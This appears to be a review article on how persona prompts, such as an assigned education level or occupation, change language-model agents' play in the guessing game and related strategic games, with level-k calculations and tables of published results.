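# Persona prompts and strategic reasoning: how assigned backgrounds change the play of language model agents

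## Persona prompts, strategic games and how reasoning depth is measured

A persona prompt is text that tells a language model to act as a described person, for instance a retired teacher, a 30-year-old man with a high-school education, or a professor of game theory. Researchers usually use these prompts to pilot surveys, replicate experiments, and populate social simulations (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*). A language model that makes decisions in a game or simulation is called an agent. Many of its decisions are strategic, meaning that a player's best move depends on what the others do.

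Strategic settings, unlike surveys, raise the question of whether a persona changes how a model reasons about the other players or only how it talks. A model told that it is an economist may repeatedly mention equilibrium and then make the same move as a copy told that it is an artist. Even if their moves differ, the cause may have little to do with reasoning. Zhou and colleagues remark that it is easy to get a model to change its answers along with the persona, but hard to know what the changes mean. Game theory offers some help because in certain games a player's choice gives some evidence of how far the player thought ahead, though this evidence is easy to misread.

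### What a persona prompt supplies

The simplest persona prompt is a list of facts. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) includes a version with four lines: sex, age, education and income. In a longer version, a language model turns the same facts into a second-person description of 120 to 150 words, starting with something like "Your name is". It adds a name, a personality, hobbies, an occupation, a most memorable experience and a current life goal. Both versions are background profiles, meaning persona prompts built from facts such as education, occupation, age or sex. Experimenters often have a second model expand such facts into a short biography, as in the longer version. This makes it harder to attribute the agent's later behavior to the four facts the experimenter chose, because the personality or life goal that the writing model added might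 be the cause.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2024) automated this procedure for large populations in *Very Large-Scale Multi-Agent Simulation in AgentScope*. The user specifies the distributions of age, gender, occupation, nationality and education. The software draws values for each agent, and a language model turns them into a biography. The game prompt then includes the instruction to "make sure your behavior fits the following character background". Pan and colleagues used these biographies to have agents play a number-guessing game as artists, economists, professors of game theory and others.

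Demographic facts are the most common ingredient. *Using AI for User Representation* (2025), an analysis of 83 persona prompts, counted 150 pieces of information about the person, of which 78 were demographic. For strategic play, though, it is useful to separate such facts from two other things that a persona may supply:

- **Facts about a person**, such as age or education. These do not by themselves alter which move is best.
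- **A trait or a goal**, such as being selfish or wanting to protect the environment. This alters what the agent is supposed to be after, or how it goes about getting it. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025), for example, asks whether personality traits turn into actual rules of play in a board game of world conquest.
- **Knowledge or skill**, as in "you are an expert in game theory". This bears on how well the agent should play, whatever it is after.

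Real profiles mix them. "Economist" names a job, but it also implies training in game theory and, by stereotype, an interest in money. The survey *From Persona to Personalization* (2024) classifies personas by who is being portrayed, separating demographic personas from well-known characters such as Socrates and from profiles built from one user's own data. This classification is less helpful for working out why a move changed.

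*Principled Personas* (2025) proposes that an expert persona should help or at least do no harm, that attributes relevant to the task should affect the results, and that irrelevant ones should not change performance. In its tests, irrelevant details such as names or colours often made performance worse, even in the largest models. A change in play after a profile is added is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the model used the profile's meaning.

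### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

In a simple game, two players each choose, without talking, between a solo project and a shared one. The solo project earns a player 3 whatever the other does. The shared project earns each player 4 if both choose it, but a player who chooses it alone earns 0. These numbers are called payoffs, the amounts a player receives for each combination of choices.

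A best response is the choice with the highest payoff given what the other player does. If the partner chooses the shared project, the best response is to share (4 beats 3), and if the partner works solo, it is to work solo (3 beats 0). For a player who is unsure what the partner will do, sharing has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that the partner shares is above three in four. Two perfectly competent players can therefore make opposite choices because they disagree about how likely the partner is to share.

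A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. This game has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, one where both share and one where both work solo. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) point out in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* that equilibrium rests on two separate assumptions: players respond rationally to their beliefs, and those beliefs match what the others actually do. A player can respond rationally to mistaken beliefs.

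### The guessing game and the level-k ladder

The game researchers use most often to measure depth of reasoning is the guessing game, also called the p-beauty contest. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to p times the average wins, where p is usually two thirds. The only Nash equilibrium in the usual version is for everyone to name 0. If everyone named 30, the target would be 20, and any player would do better by naming a lower number. The same holds for every number above 0.

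People seldom start at 0, and Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, proposed a way to describe where they do start. A player who does not reason about others, called level 0, picks at random or picks something salient, which gives 50 on average. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and names two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that the others are at level 1 and names 22.2, a level-3 player names 14.8, and so on towards 0. In general a level-k player names

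50 × (2/3)^k.

Strictly, a player's own number also moves the average a little, but in a group of 15 or more the difference is small.

The level-k model makes the rather odd assumption that each player believes all the others are exactly one step behind. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer and colleagues, a player instead expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The model assumes that the steps of thinking in a population follow a Poisson distribution (a standard distribution for counts, fully described by its mean), and that each player knows the relative shares of those who think less but overlooks everyone who thinks as much or more. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, give an example with a mean of 1.5 steps. A two-step player then expects 40% of the others to be at step 0 and 60% at step 1. The expected average is 0.4 ×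 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and two thirds of that is 26.7, compared with 22.2 in the level-k model. Repeating the calculation for further steps gives the following.

| Steps of reasoning | Level-k | Cognitive hierarchy (mean of 1.5 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| Very many | approaches 0 | about 22.3 |

The right-hand column levels off at about 22, which is the number someone would name if they thought a hundred steps ahead but knew that most people think one or two. The mean of 1.5 is also realistic for people. Camerer and colleagues estimated it for 24 sets of data from guessing games, and the median of their estimates was 1.61.

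### Why a low number is not the same as a good one

Winning depends on what the others choose, so naming 0 is a poor choice unless nearly everyone else is close to 0 as well. In the four sessions that Nagel ran with p = 2/3, the average first choice was 36.7. The best number would have been about 25, near the second step of the ladder, and about a quarter of the choices fell there. Nobody named 0. A participant who had worked out the equilibrium and named 0 would have lost to people who had thought much less.

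Nagel announced the results after each round, and the median choice fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round, depending on the session, to between 3 and 10 in the fourth. The choices fell mostly because the starting point fell, rather than because participants learned to think further ahead. When Nagel measured each choice from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common choice was still about two steps down in every round. So a lower choice does not establish deeper reasoning, even when the same people play the same game.

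Choosing 0 is risky except in a two-player game, where it can never lose because two thirds of the average always lies closer to the lower number. If the players name 0 and 90, for example, the target is 30. In larger groups, Kader and Lee note, deeper reasoning does not always bring a better outcome.

### The depth a model shows without any persona

Language models have a measurable reasoning depth even without an assigned background. Kader and Lee had six models from 2023 to 2025 each play the standard game 100 times, then estimated the mean number of reasoning steps that best fitted each model's answers. The estimate was 4.4 steps for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, and 0.9 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had no such training.

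These figures do not carry over well to other games. When Kader and Lee raised the fraction from 2/3 to 4/3, so that each step of reasoning leads up towards 100, o1-preview dropped to about one step and the other five models to zero, although all six had correctly answered questions about the rules and about best responses. Kader and Lee suspect that the models had mostly seen the downward version in training. If so, part of their apparent depth in the standard game comes from familiarity with a famous puzzle. Consistent with this, Teo (2026) concludes in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters play at a fixed level, which depends on their size and which they seem to retrieve by recognising the type of game.

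If an agent with an economist persona names 15, we therefore can't conclude anything about economists until we know what the same model names without the persona text and with everything else unchanged. This comparison is the no-persona baseline.

### Three causes of a changed choice

Suppose the baseline is in place, and an agent names 33 as an artist and 22 as an economist. There are at least three explanations. (For a language model, words such as "believe" and "want" are shorthand for what its text states and what its choices imply.)

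**Depth of reasoning.** The agent carries out one step as an artist and two as an economist.

**Belief about opponents.** The agent could carry out many steps of reasoning in either role, but it expects the others to average 50 when it plays an artist and 33 when it plays an economist. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) looks for this kind of change in the guessing game by altering only what the prompt tells the model about its opponents.

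The artist may not be trying to win, and may name 33 because it suits the character. People don't always try to win either. In Nagel's 4/3 sessions, where 100 was soon the best answer, some participants wrote that they had chosen another number to pull the average back down, or because a share of the prize was too small to make the obvious answer worthwhile.

A player's level in the level-k model can reflect either depth of reasoning or beliefs about opponents, since each level is defined by both. Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, describe the term "level-k" as ambiguous on this point and argue that experimenters can read the levels they estimate as beliefs about opponents instead of as limits on thought. Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, give the example of a person who understands five steps but plays at level 3 because that is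 the right reply to an opponent at level 2. To separate the two causes, they gave participants a tutorial on the theory of the game, with no information about how others play, and then had them play again against people who had not received it. A player whose earlier choice depended only on beliefs should not change it after the tutorial. Many did change when they faced opponents they regarded as more sophisticated, so their own understanding had limited their earlier choices. Alaoui and Penta conclude that neither cause alone explains behaviour.

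With language models, a researcher can write the opponent's depth of reasoning into the prompt. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, did this with four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. They first had to find suitable games, because in many games different depths lead to the same move. For example, if two players divide ten items and a level-0 player claims six, a level-1 player claims the remaining four, and a level-2 player claims six again, just like the level-0 player. In games where each depth leads to a different move, the models reasoned accurately up to ten steps. Their errors came from taking the wrong number of steps, not from miscalculating the best response. Accuracy fell sharply when the models had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 past moves. Since models of this strength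 can reason through many steps, a persona that makes their play look shallower probably does so by changing the agent's beliefs or aims.

Persona experiments rarely hold any of the three causes fixed. Zhou and colleagues change one attribute at a time, across 57 attributes, and measure how far the model's preference shifts between two answers. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025) adds demographic features to the prompt and repeats the same games. These designs can show which words in a profile matter, but the words may still act through any of the three causes. An agent given the profile of a game-theory professor might reason through more steps, which lowers its number, but also have a poor opinion of the other players, which raises it. Pan and colleagues observed agents with that profile adjusting their numbers because others might not be rational enough. If the two effects cancel, the professor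 names the same number as the artist after quite different reasoning.

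## Education and occupation in the number-guessing game

The game-theory professors who doubted their opponents come from an early large test of persona prompts in a strategic game. Pan and colleagues, at Alibaba and Renmin University of China, ran it in 2024 to demonstrate new features of AgentScope, a platform for building multi-agent systems. They were mainly interested in scale, and in one run a million copies of Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, played the guessing game in 12 minutes on four machines. The persona experiments are a smaller part of the work, but they test eleven backgrounds in the same game under the same rules, so they give some idea of how much a stated education or occupation changed the way that year's open models played.

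### How a population share becomes a character

AgentScope draws facts about each agent from population shares and has a language model expand them into a biography. The sample settings file specifies 1,000 people, half of them male, with a fifth at each of five education levels. The software writes each agent's values in JSON, a plain-text format of labels and values, and inserts them into a meta prompt, a prompt used to produce text for other prompts. GPT-4o follows the meta prompt to write a name, age, gender and job, and a paragraph about the character's personality. The software changes the random seed and the temperature (a setting for how much chance affects word choice) so that the biographies differ. The finished biography goes into the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before it acts.

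One published profile, generated for a person with a bachelor's degree, describes Thomas Reed, a 29-year-old software engineer who studied computer science. He is described as meticulous, driven, analytical, and creative in solving problems. He likes working in a team, and in his free time he follows new technology and contributes to open-source projects. The settings file contained almost none of these details.

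The game prompt opens with an instruction to fit the character. After the rules, it includes an instruction to "strictly follow" the background, then a request to think step by step and report a number. A second call to the model extracts the number from the answer.

Pan and colleagues assigned each background to a group of 200 agents. Five groups differed in education: elementary school, high school, bachelor's degree, master's degree and Ph.D. Six others differed in occupation: professors of game theory, economists, psychologists, athletes, artists and writers. The prompt contained nothing about who the other players were.

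### Guesses without a profile

Most models of that period reasoned very little in this game when they had no profile and no encouragement to think. Lu (2024), in *Strategic Interactions between Large Language Models-based Agents in Beauty Contests*, analysed 150 sessions in which nine agents, each running on a different model, named one number. The upper limit changed from session to session, up to 1,000, and Lu rescaled the answers to the usual range of 0 to 100. ChatGLM2 produced no usable answers. The other eight models had these averages and medians:

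| Model | Average guess | Median guess |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 38.9 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4 | 41.1 | 44.4 |
| Claude 2 | 41.6 | 33.3 |
| Claude 1 | 47.7 | 49.3 |
| PaLM | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Baichuan 2 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| ChatGLM3 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| Llama 2 | 59.5 | 62.7 |

Lu places all the models between level 0 and level 1 on average. GPT-4's median of 44.4 is hard to classify because it falls between levels when counting starts from 50, about a third of a step down. It is also two thirds of two thirds of 100, which a player reaches by noticing that the target can never exceed 66.7 and that, if everyone else notices this too, it can't exceed 44.4. Counting from 100 puts GPT-4's median at two full steps and raises the averages for Lu's models to between 1 and 2.5 steps.

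This ambiguity affects the level of a single guess but not the distance between two guesses. The number of steps from a guess *a* down to a guess *b* is

ln(*a*/*b*) / ln(1.5),

whatever the starting point. Comparisons between personas are therefore on firmer ground than statements such as "the economist is a level-2 player".

Pan and colleagues began from a similar baseline. Their plainest prompt gave the rules and told the agent to report its number directly, "without additional information". Most of their models answered around 50. They then replaced that instruction with one to think step by step before reporting a number. With Qwen2-72B, a large open model from Alibaba, the winning number, which is two thirds of the average guess, fell from 33.70 to 12.76. The average guess therefore fell from about 50.6 to about 19.1, a drop of 2.4 steps on the ladder.

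Models of this generation can calculate only in their written answers, which helps explain the size of the drop. A model that may write only a number has to produce it without first writing the intermediate results 33.3 and 22.2. With Llama3-8B, the step-by-step instruction made the answers more than 150 times as long. The instruction also lowered guesses more than repeated play did. When Qwen2-72B agents played several rounds and learned the winning number after each one, those without the instruction still averaged 25.2 in the fifth round, which is higher than the first guess of those with it. By then, the agents with the instruction had come down to 2.0.

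### How large the education gaps were

The average guess generally fell as the assigned education level rose. The largest gap between the average guesses of any two education levels was 3.49 for Mixtral 8x22B (32.73 against 29.24), 5.72 for Llama3-70B and 8.24 for Qwen2-72B. Game theory professors and economists tended to guess lower numbers than psychologists, athletes, artists and writers.

The same gap in points covers more steps of reasoning when guesses are lower, because the steps are closer together there. For Mixtral, both groups' averages are known, and the gap is 0.3 of a step. For the other two models, the following table gives the gap in steps under two assumptions about the less educated group's average guess.

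| Model | Largest gap between education levels | Steps, if the higher average was 33.3 | Steps, if it was 22.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 5.72 points | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2-72B | 8.24 points | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The most responsive model's guesses moved by roughly one step between its extreme education levels, and the least responsive model's moved by a third of a step. The step-by-step instruction had shifted Qwen2-72B's guesses by almost four times as many points as the largest education gap.

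The education text, or something that came with it, still changed the answers of Qwen2-72B. In a separate run with 1,000 Qwen2-72B agents and no profiles, guesses had a standard deviation of 8.2. If the profiled agents varied about as much, the difference between the averages of two groups of 200 would have a standard error of about 0.8, so a gap of 8.24 is about ten times what chance would typically produce.

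Pan and colleagues describe the lower numbers of the more educated agents as more rational. The lower numbers were also better here, but only slightly. If the five Mixtral groups had played against each other, the overall average would have been between 29.2 and 32.7, so the winning number would have been between 19.5 and 21.8. The lowest group's average would still have been at least seven points too high, twice the gap between the lowest and highest groups' averages.

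The profiled agents were also told to think step by step, so their no-persona baseline is the group of unprofiled agents given the same instruction. For Qwen2-72B, that baseline averaged about 19.1. Mixtral averaged 31.69 with neither a profile nor the instruction. With the instruction alone, its guesses dropped markedly, and more than 30% of its agents named a number around 0. With both the instruction and a profile, every education group averaged between 29 and 33, close to the model's original average. Playing any character, even one with a doctorate, thus appears to have cancelled roughly the whole effect of the step-by-step instruction on Mixtral. This effect of having a profile may well be larger than the effect of education, but comparing only the five education levels would not show it.

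### What comes with a degree

GPT-4o tends to add details to a profile that suit the degree, so comparing degrees also means comparing jobs and talents, and it is hard to say that education itself caused the differences. The Ph.D. holder in the published transcripts is a research scientist who says that the work involves statistics and probabilities. Thomas Reed's sharp analytical mind fits the same stereotype.

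The problem is worse for the lowest level. In the transcript that Pan and colleagues publish, the "elementary school" character is Emily, a ten-year-old still at school, rather than an adult who left school at eleven. The agent remarks that Emily's thinking would be simpler than an older player's, works out two thirds of 50 as 32, and settles on 30, partly because the number "sounds nice". If many of the 200 profiles in that group were children, the difference between the lowest and highest education levels is partly a difference in age. A clean test would fix each character's age, job and personality and change only the education level.

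Emily's answer also shows the effect of the instruction to follow the background strictly, as the agent deliberately calculates a little badly. An experiment with this instruction measures how a model portrays education when told to make the portrayal visible. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when a user mentions a degree in passing.

Transcripts of the more educated characters are weak evidence that their profiles improved their reasoning, because a Qwen2-72B agent with no profile reasons in much the same way. The Ph.D. holder goes from 50 to 33.3 to 22.2 and names 15. The professor of game theory follows the same path, explains that other players will probably stop a step earlier, and also names 15. The agent with no profile likewise remarks that real players do not think to unlimited depth, and it names 14.

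Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, give a more general reason for caution. They rewrote seven economic games, including the guessing game, in many ways that left the payoffs unchanged. In an ultimatum game, for example, the proposer might be "Participant 365" in one version and "Employee 47" in another. For each game, they fitted a simple statistical model of how a language model's choices depended on the payoffs in some versions, then tested it on another version. It often predicted choices less accurately than a statistical model fitted directly to that version. The five language models they tested included GPT-4.1-nano and Llama-3.1-70B. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, was more consistent than the others. A biography also adds a lot of text without changing the payoffs, so we should expect it to shift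 choices somewhat whatever it says. There is no particular reason for the effects of incidental wording to follow years of schooling, so the ordering by education in Pan and colleagues' results is better evidence that models respond to a biography's meaning than any single gap is.

### Recognising a famous puzzle

Of the eleven backgrounds, only "professor in game theory" names the field in which this game is a standard example. The label might make the agent reason further, or it might only make the model recall a solution from its training data. Transcripts from agents without a profile show that the models often recognised the game. Mixtral, for example, identified it by name, stated that the equilibrium is 0, and answered 0.

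Pan and colleagues tested the role of prior knowledge by running the game with the fractions 1/2 and 51/100, again without profiles. The two games are practically identical for a player who calculates. The winning number was 6.21 with 1/2 and 11.85 with 51/100, and more agents in the 51/100 version chose numbers around 50. When the researchers added a note to the 51/100 prompt that the game was a variation of the famous two-thirds game, the winning number fell to 6.46.

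These figures are easier to compare as average guesses.

| Version of the game | Winning number | Average guess | Steps below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 of the average | 6.21 | 12.4 | 2.0 |
| 51/100 of the average | 11.85 | 23.2 | 1.1 |
| 51/100, with the note | 6.46 | 12.7 | 2.0 |

The agents reasoned about one step less deeply when the game used an unfamiliar fraction, and adding a sentence that named the famous game restored that step. Varying the education level across its whole range changed Qwen2-72B's reasoning by roughly one step at most. The added sentence only identifies a similar puzzle, with no information about the rules or the other players, and a profile that mentions game theory could easily do the same.

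One agent that failed in the 51/100 game argued that if everyone picks 51, then 51/100 of the average is still 51, and reported 51. The correct figure is 26. *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a related oddity for GPT-3.5. Its average guess over twenty rounds was 34.59 both when the fraction was 2/3 and when it was 1/2, which is hard to explain if the model was multiplying by the fraction.

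Some agents calculated their guesses instead of only reciting a known answer. In a further variant, the target was 5 plus half the average. The equilibrium is then 10, since 5 + 10/2 = 10, so a memorised answer of 0 does not help. Some Qwen2-72B and Mixtral agents worked out 10 in the first round, and their guesses approached it in later rounds. Another agent correctly calculated 30, then 20, then 15, but then recalled that games of this type usually end at the lower boundary and reported 0. The same models evidently both calculate and recall, sometimes in the same answer. An occupation label could affect either process, and the occupation results alone do not show which.

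### Framing, model size and the type of game

Teo (2026) describes models as players with a fixed level, and recall plays a larger part in this account. The experiments use no personas, but they measure how much a prompt's framing matters compared with other settings an experimenter chooses. Teo tested Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, in 360 combinations of five settings: model size (six sizes), temperature, the numerical precision of the stored weights, whether the model had been trained to follow instructions, and the framing.

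In the guessing game, guesses mostly fell as the models grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with two exceptions. The 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.44 with almost no variation at every temperature, the same number GPT-4 tended to guess in Lu's sessions. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 with its weights stored at four bits each and about 44.5 at eight bits. Few readers of a simulation study would notice this technical setting, yet it moved the guess by more than 40 points, far more than any education gap in Pan and colleagues' results.

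Teo tested framing in a different game, the public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains from contributions while each individual gains by keeping tokens. One prompt referred neutrally to participants, another to teammates, and a third to rivals. Averaged over all model sizes, the framing had no statistically significant effect on contributions, but under the competitive framing smaller models contributed more and larger models less. Teo takes this to mean that only the larger models understood what the framing implied. The competitive prompt also told agents to maximise their own earnings, so it changed the stated aim as well as the tone.

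The instruction-trained 32-billion-parameter model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it lasted ten rounds. This agrees with theory, since cooperation can be worthwhile if there may always be another round. Yet when the prompt announced the final round, the model mostly went on contributing its usual amount, although it had nothing left to gain from cooperating. This behaviour is part of Teo's evidence for recall. The evidence covers one family of models up to 32 billion parameters, and Teo notes that larger models in other work do stop cooperating in the last round.

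In persona research, then, an effect found at one model size may vanish or change sign at another. Teo's data also give a reason to use profiles, because identical agents cluster around one answer and raising the temperature only scatters choices around it. Pooling agents with different settings raised the relative spread of choices from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. Teo therefore recommends making the agents themselves different. Profiles are an obvious way to do that, but if changing the education level from elementary school to doctorate moves the average by a step or less, they may supply less variety than their biographies suggest.

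### Expert roles in other tests

Two further studies from 2024 directly compared a role with a step-by-step instruction, and their results differ on how much a role helps. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *K-Level Reasoning*, had GPT-4 guess 0.8 of the average in a range from 1 to 100. With a plain prompt, its first guess implied 0.25 steps of reasoning. Adding a "Game Expert" persona raised that to 0.89, and asking for step-by-step reasoning instead raised it to 1.25, so the persona's gain was almost two thirds of the instruction's. The two were closer in win rates. In ten-round games against four opponents with the plain prompt, the expert won 62% of the rounds and the step-by-step player 67%, compared with 43% for a player that also had the plain prompt.

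Huang and colleagues found a much smaller effect from assigning a role. They tested GPT-3.5 in eight games and scored it from 0 to 100, mostly by how close its choices were to the theoretical optimum. Telling the model to reason step by step raised its overall score from 45.9 to 57.9. Assigning it the role of a mathematician raised the score by 0.6 points.

The difference may come from the models, the games or the wording of the roles. An expert role may help mainly when it leads the model to write out reasoning it would otherwise have skipped. GPT-4 had room to improve in this way under the plain prompt, but Pan and colleagues' agents had much less because they were all already told to think step by step. If so, part of the apparent benefit of expertise under a plain prompt comes from written reasoning, and that part should shrink when the baseline prompt also asks for such reasoning.

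### A closer repeat with a baseline

*Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) is the closest later repeat of the education and occupation test, and it includes a baseline that Pan and colleagues' test lacked. It simulates an earlier experiment with students and game-theory professionals. The agents played a two-player version of the game, in which each predicted the other's guess and then chose a number. The researchers disguised the game's description to make recall less likely. In the baseline runs, the agents had no profile. In another set, they were either first-year students "with no game-theoretic knowledge" or professors with expert knowledge of game theory.

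| Model | No profile | Student | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.2 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.7 | 28.9 | 25.2 |

Both models guessed about 3.6 points lower as a professor than as a student, but the gap arose differently in each. GPT-4o guessed about the same without a profile as it did as a professor, and the student profile raised its guesses, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku's guesses without a profile were close to its guesses as a student, and the professor profile lowered them. With 15 games for each profile, differences of less than a point mean little. A baseline without a profile is needed to tell whether a gap between two personas comes from a model acting less capable than usual or more capable.

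Trencsenyi and colleagues also counted the layers of belief about beliefs in each agent's written reasoning. GPT-4o averaged 1.8 layers as a student, 2.3 without a profile and 2.4 as a professor. Haiku averaged 2.0, 2.2 and 2.5. Both models reasoned more deeply as professors than as students, which agrees with their guesses. But across models the count was only weakly related to the guesses. Without a profile, GPT-4o and Haiku averaged almost the same number of layers, yet their guesses were 18 points apart.

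Choosing 0 in the two-player game is a stricter test of expertise than choosing a low number, because an expert should see that 0 is safe whatever the opponent chooses. More than a third of the human professionals in the original experiment chose 0. None of the agents did, including those with the profile of a game theory professor. Trencsenyi and colleagues suspect that the models carried over reasoning from the more familiar game with many players. The profile led the agents to reason slightly further about other players' guesses, but not to see that the two-player game doesn't require this reasoning.

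### Models of 2026

No one appears to have published a repeat of the education or occupation comparison with 2026 models. The older figures probably do not carry over, because the leading models now reason before they answer whether or not the prompt asks for it. That removes most of the difference between answering directly and thinking step by step, which was by far the largest effect in the AgentScope experiments. It is still unclear whether a profile changes how many levels of strategic reasoning such a model uses.

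*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models play the guessing game without personas against records of real people's choices on MobLab, a platform for economic experiments. The models' task was to win, not to imitate anyone. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, won 17% of their sessions. Claude Opus 5 won 16%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 12%, GPT-5.6 Sol 10% and GPT-5.4 8%. How poor these rates are depends on the number of players in a session, since a player in a group of ten would win one time in ten by luck.

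The order of the models is more informative. GPT-4.1, an older model that does not reason before answering, won about twice as often as GPT-5.4, which does. Yet GPT-5.4 solved 96% of the problems in an economics contest and GPT-4.1 only 78%, so skill at economics problems evidently did not carry over to anticipating ordinary people. GPT-5.4 may have lost more often because it reasoned too many steps ahead and guessed too low, though the win rates alone cannot show this. If so, a profile could improve its play by raising its guess, and an artist profile might do better than a professor profile.

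## What agents assume about other players' rationality

In the guessing game, an agent may name a high number because it has not thought far ahead, or because it has but expects the other players to name high numbers. A persona can influence that expectation even when the game prompt contains nothing about the other players. Experimenters have also changed this expectation directly by stating that all players are rational or describing the opponents.

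### The best reply to a mixed group

A player who wants to win should estimate the average of all the numbers and name two thirds of it. Suppose an agent expects half of the players to name 50 and the other half to name 33.3. The expected average is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 33.3 = 41.7, and the best reply is two thirds of that, or 27.8. In general, if the agent expects a share q₀ of the players to be at level 0, a share q₁ at level 1 and so on, its best reply is

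(2/3) × (q₀ × 50 + q₁ × 33.3 + q₂ × 22.2 + …).

In a small group, the player's own number also affects the target, so with three players and the same beliefs, the number that hits the target exactly is 23.8.

| What the player expects of the others | Expected average | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone names 50 | 50 | 33.3 |
| Half name 50, half name 33.3 | 41.7 | 27.8 |
| Everyone names 33.3 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
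| Half name 33.3, half name 0 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| One in ten names 50, the rest name 0 | 5 | 3.3 |

The final calculation is equally easy in every row. A player who understands the full chain of reasoning down to 0 could hold any of these beliefs, and so could choose any of these numbers, which makes a high number poor evidence of shallow reasoning. A low number is slightly better evidence of deep reasoning, because a player has to imagine other people's reasoning to expect them to choose 22.2. But a model may simply have recalled that low answers are right.

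Researchers can also use a player's choice to calculate the average it expects. If a player in a large group is trying to win and names 20, it must expect an average of about 30, one and a half times its own number. Researchers can then compare this expected average with the opponents' actual choices.

### An identity that implies weaker opponents

The agent given the profile of a game-theory professor assumed that the other players were less strategic. The AgentScope prompt did not describe those players, so the assumption must have come from the agent's own profile. In the transcript that Pan and colleagues published, the agent writes that a professor would "likely have a higher level of strategic thinking compared to other players". It expects many of the others to stop at 22.2 and goes only one step further, to 15, "to avoid overthinking".

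A guess of 15 implies that this professor expects the others to average 22.5. People in Nagel's sessions with the same fraction averaged 36.7, so the professor actually expects more reasoning from the others than those people showed.

The transcript is a case study and does not measure how the profile affects beliefs. The sample Ph.D. persona also reports 15 but describes its opponents quite differently, explaining its number by "the rationality of others" without claiming to be cleverer than anyone. On average, professors of game theory guessed lower than artists or athletes, so if they tended to doubt their opponents, something else in the profile outweighed the doubt. To measure the effect on beliefs, researchers could have every agent predict the average before it chooses, then check whether its choice is two thirds of its prediction.

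### Telling agents that everyone is rational

Pan and colleagues also tried to change this belief without a profile. They added the sentence "All players are rational" to their step-by-step prompt, and in a further version they also stated that all players would try to guess the others' strategies and adjust their own. Qwen2-72B's average guesses in the repeated game are below, with those from the two plainer prompts for comparison.

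| Prompt | Third round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 35.30 | 25.16 |
| Step by step | 6.11 | 2.02 |
| Step by step, all players rational | 1.55 | 0.14 |
| The same, and all players guess others' strategies | 1.69 | 0.15 |

The note about rationality lowered the third-round average from 6.11 to 1.55, and the extra sentence about strategies made no difference. But the agents had seen two winning numbers by the third round, so these averages reflect both the note and what the agents had seen of the others' play.

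The rationality of all players does not by itself imply an answer near 0. A player who knows only that the others are rational should stay at or below 44.4, and if the others know this too, the limit drops to 29.6. The limit reaches 0 only with an endless chain of such knowledge, which game theorists call common knowledge of rationality. The note tells agents only that the other players are rational, so agents that answer near 0 after reading it are probably treating "rational" as a cue for the textbook solution. In one published transcript that supports this, the agent assumes that all participants "have reached a similar conclusion" and names 0.

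The note is also ambiguous. "All players" includes the agent, so the agent may read the note as an instruction to reason further as well as a description of the others. The lower numbers were better guesses among identical agents that all read the same note, but a guess of 1.55 would usually lose against ordinary people.

### Describing the opponents

Describing the opponents changes an agent's beliefs more precisely. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) reran classic experiments with a language model in place of one human participant. The 16 scenarios came from five earlier studies, with opponents ranging from first-year students to the audience of a game theory conference. Five models from 2024 played each scenario 50 times. The prompt gave the group size, the fraction and the type of opponent, but did not mention a prize.

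The next table covers the four scenarios with 18 players. The best reply is the fraction multiplied by the average of the real participants' choices.

| Opponents | Fraction | Human average | Best reply | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 10.3 | 14.7 | 16.9 | 42.1 |
| Undergraduates | 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 18.0 | 21.2 | 35.7 |
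| First-year students | 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 13.5 | 22.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 | 41.8 |
| Game theory conference | 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 37.8 |

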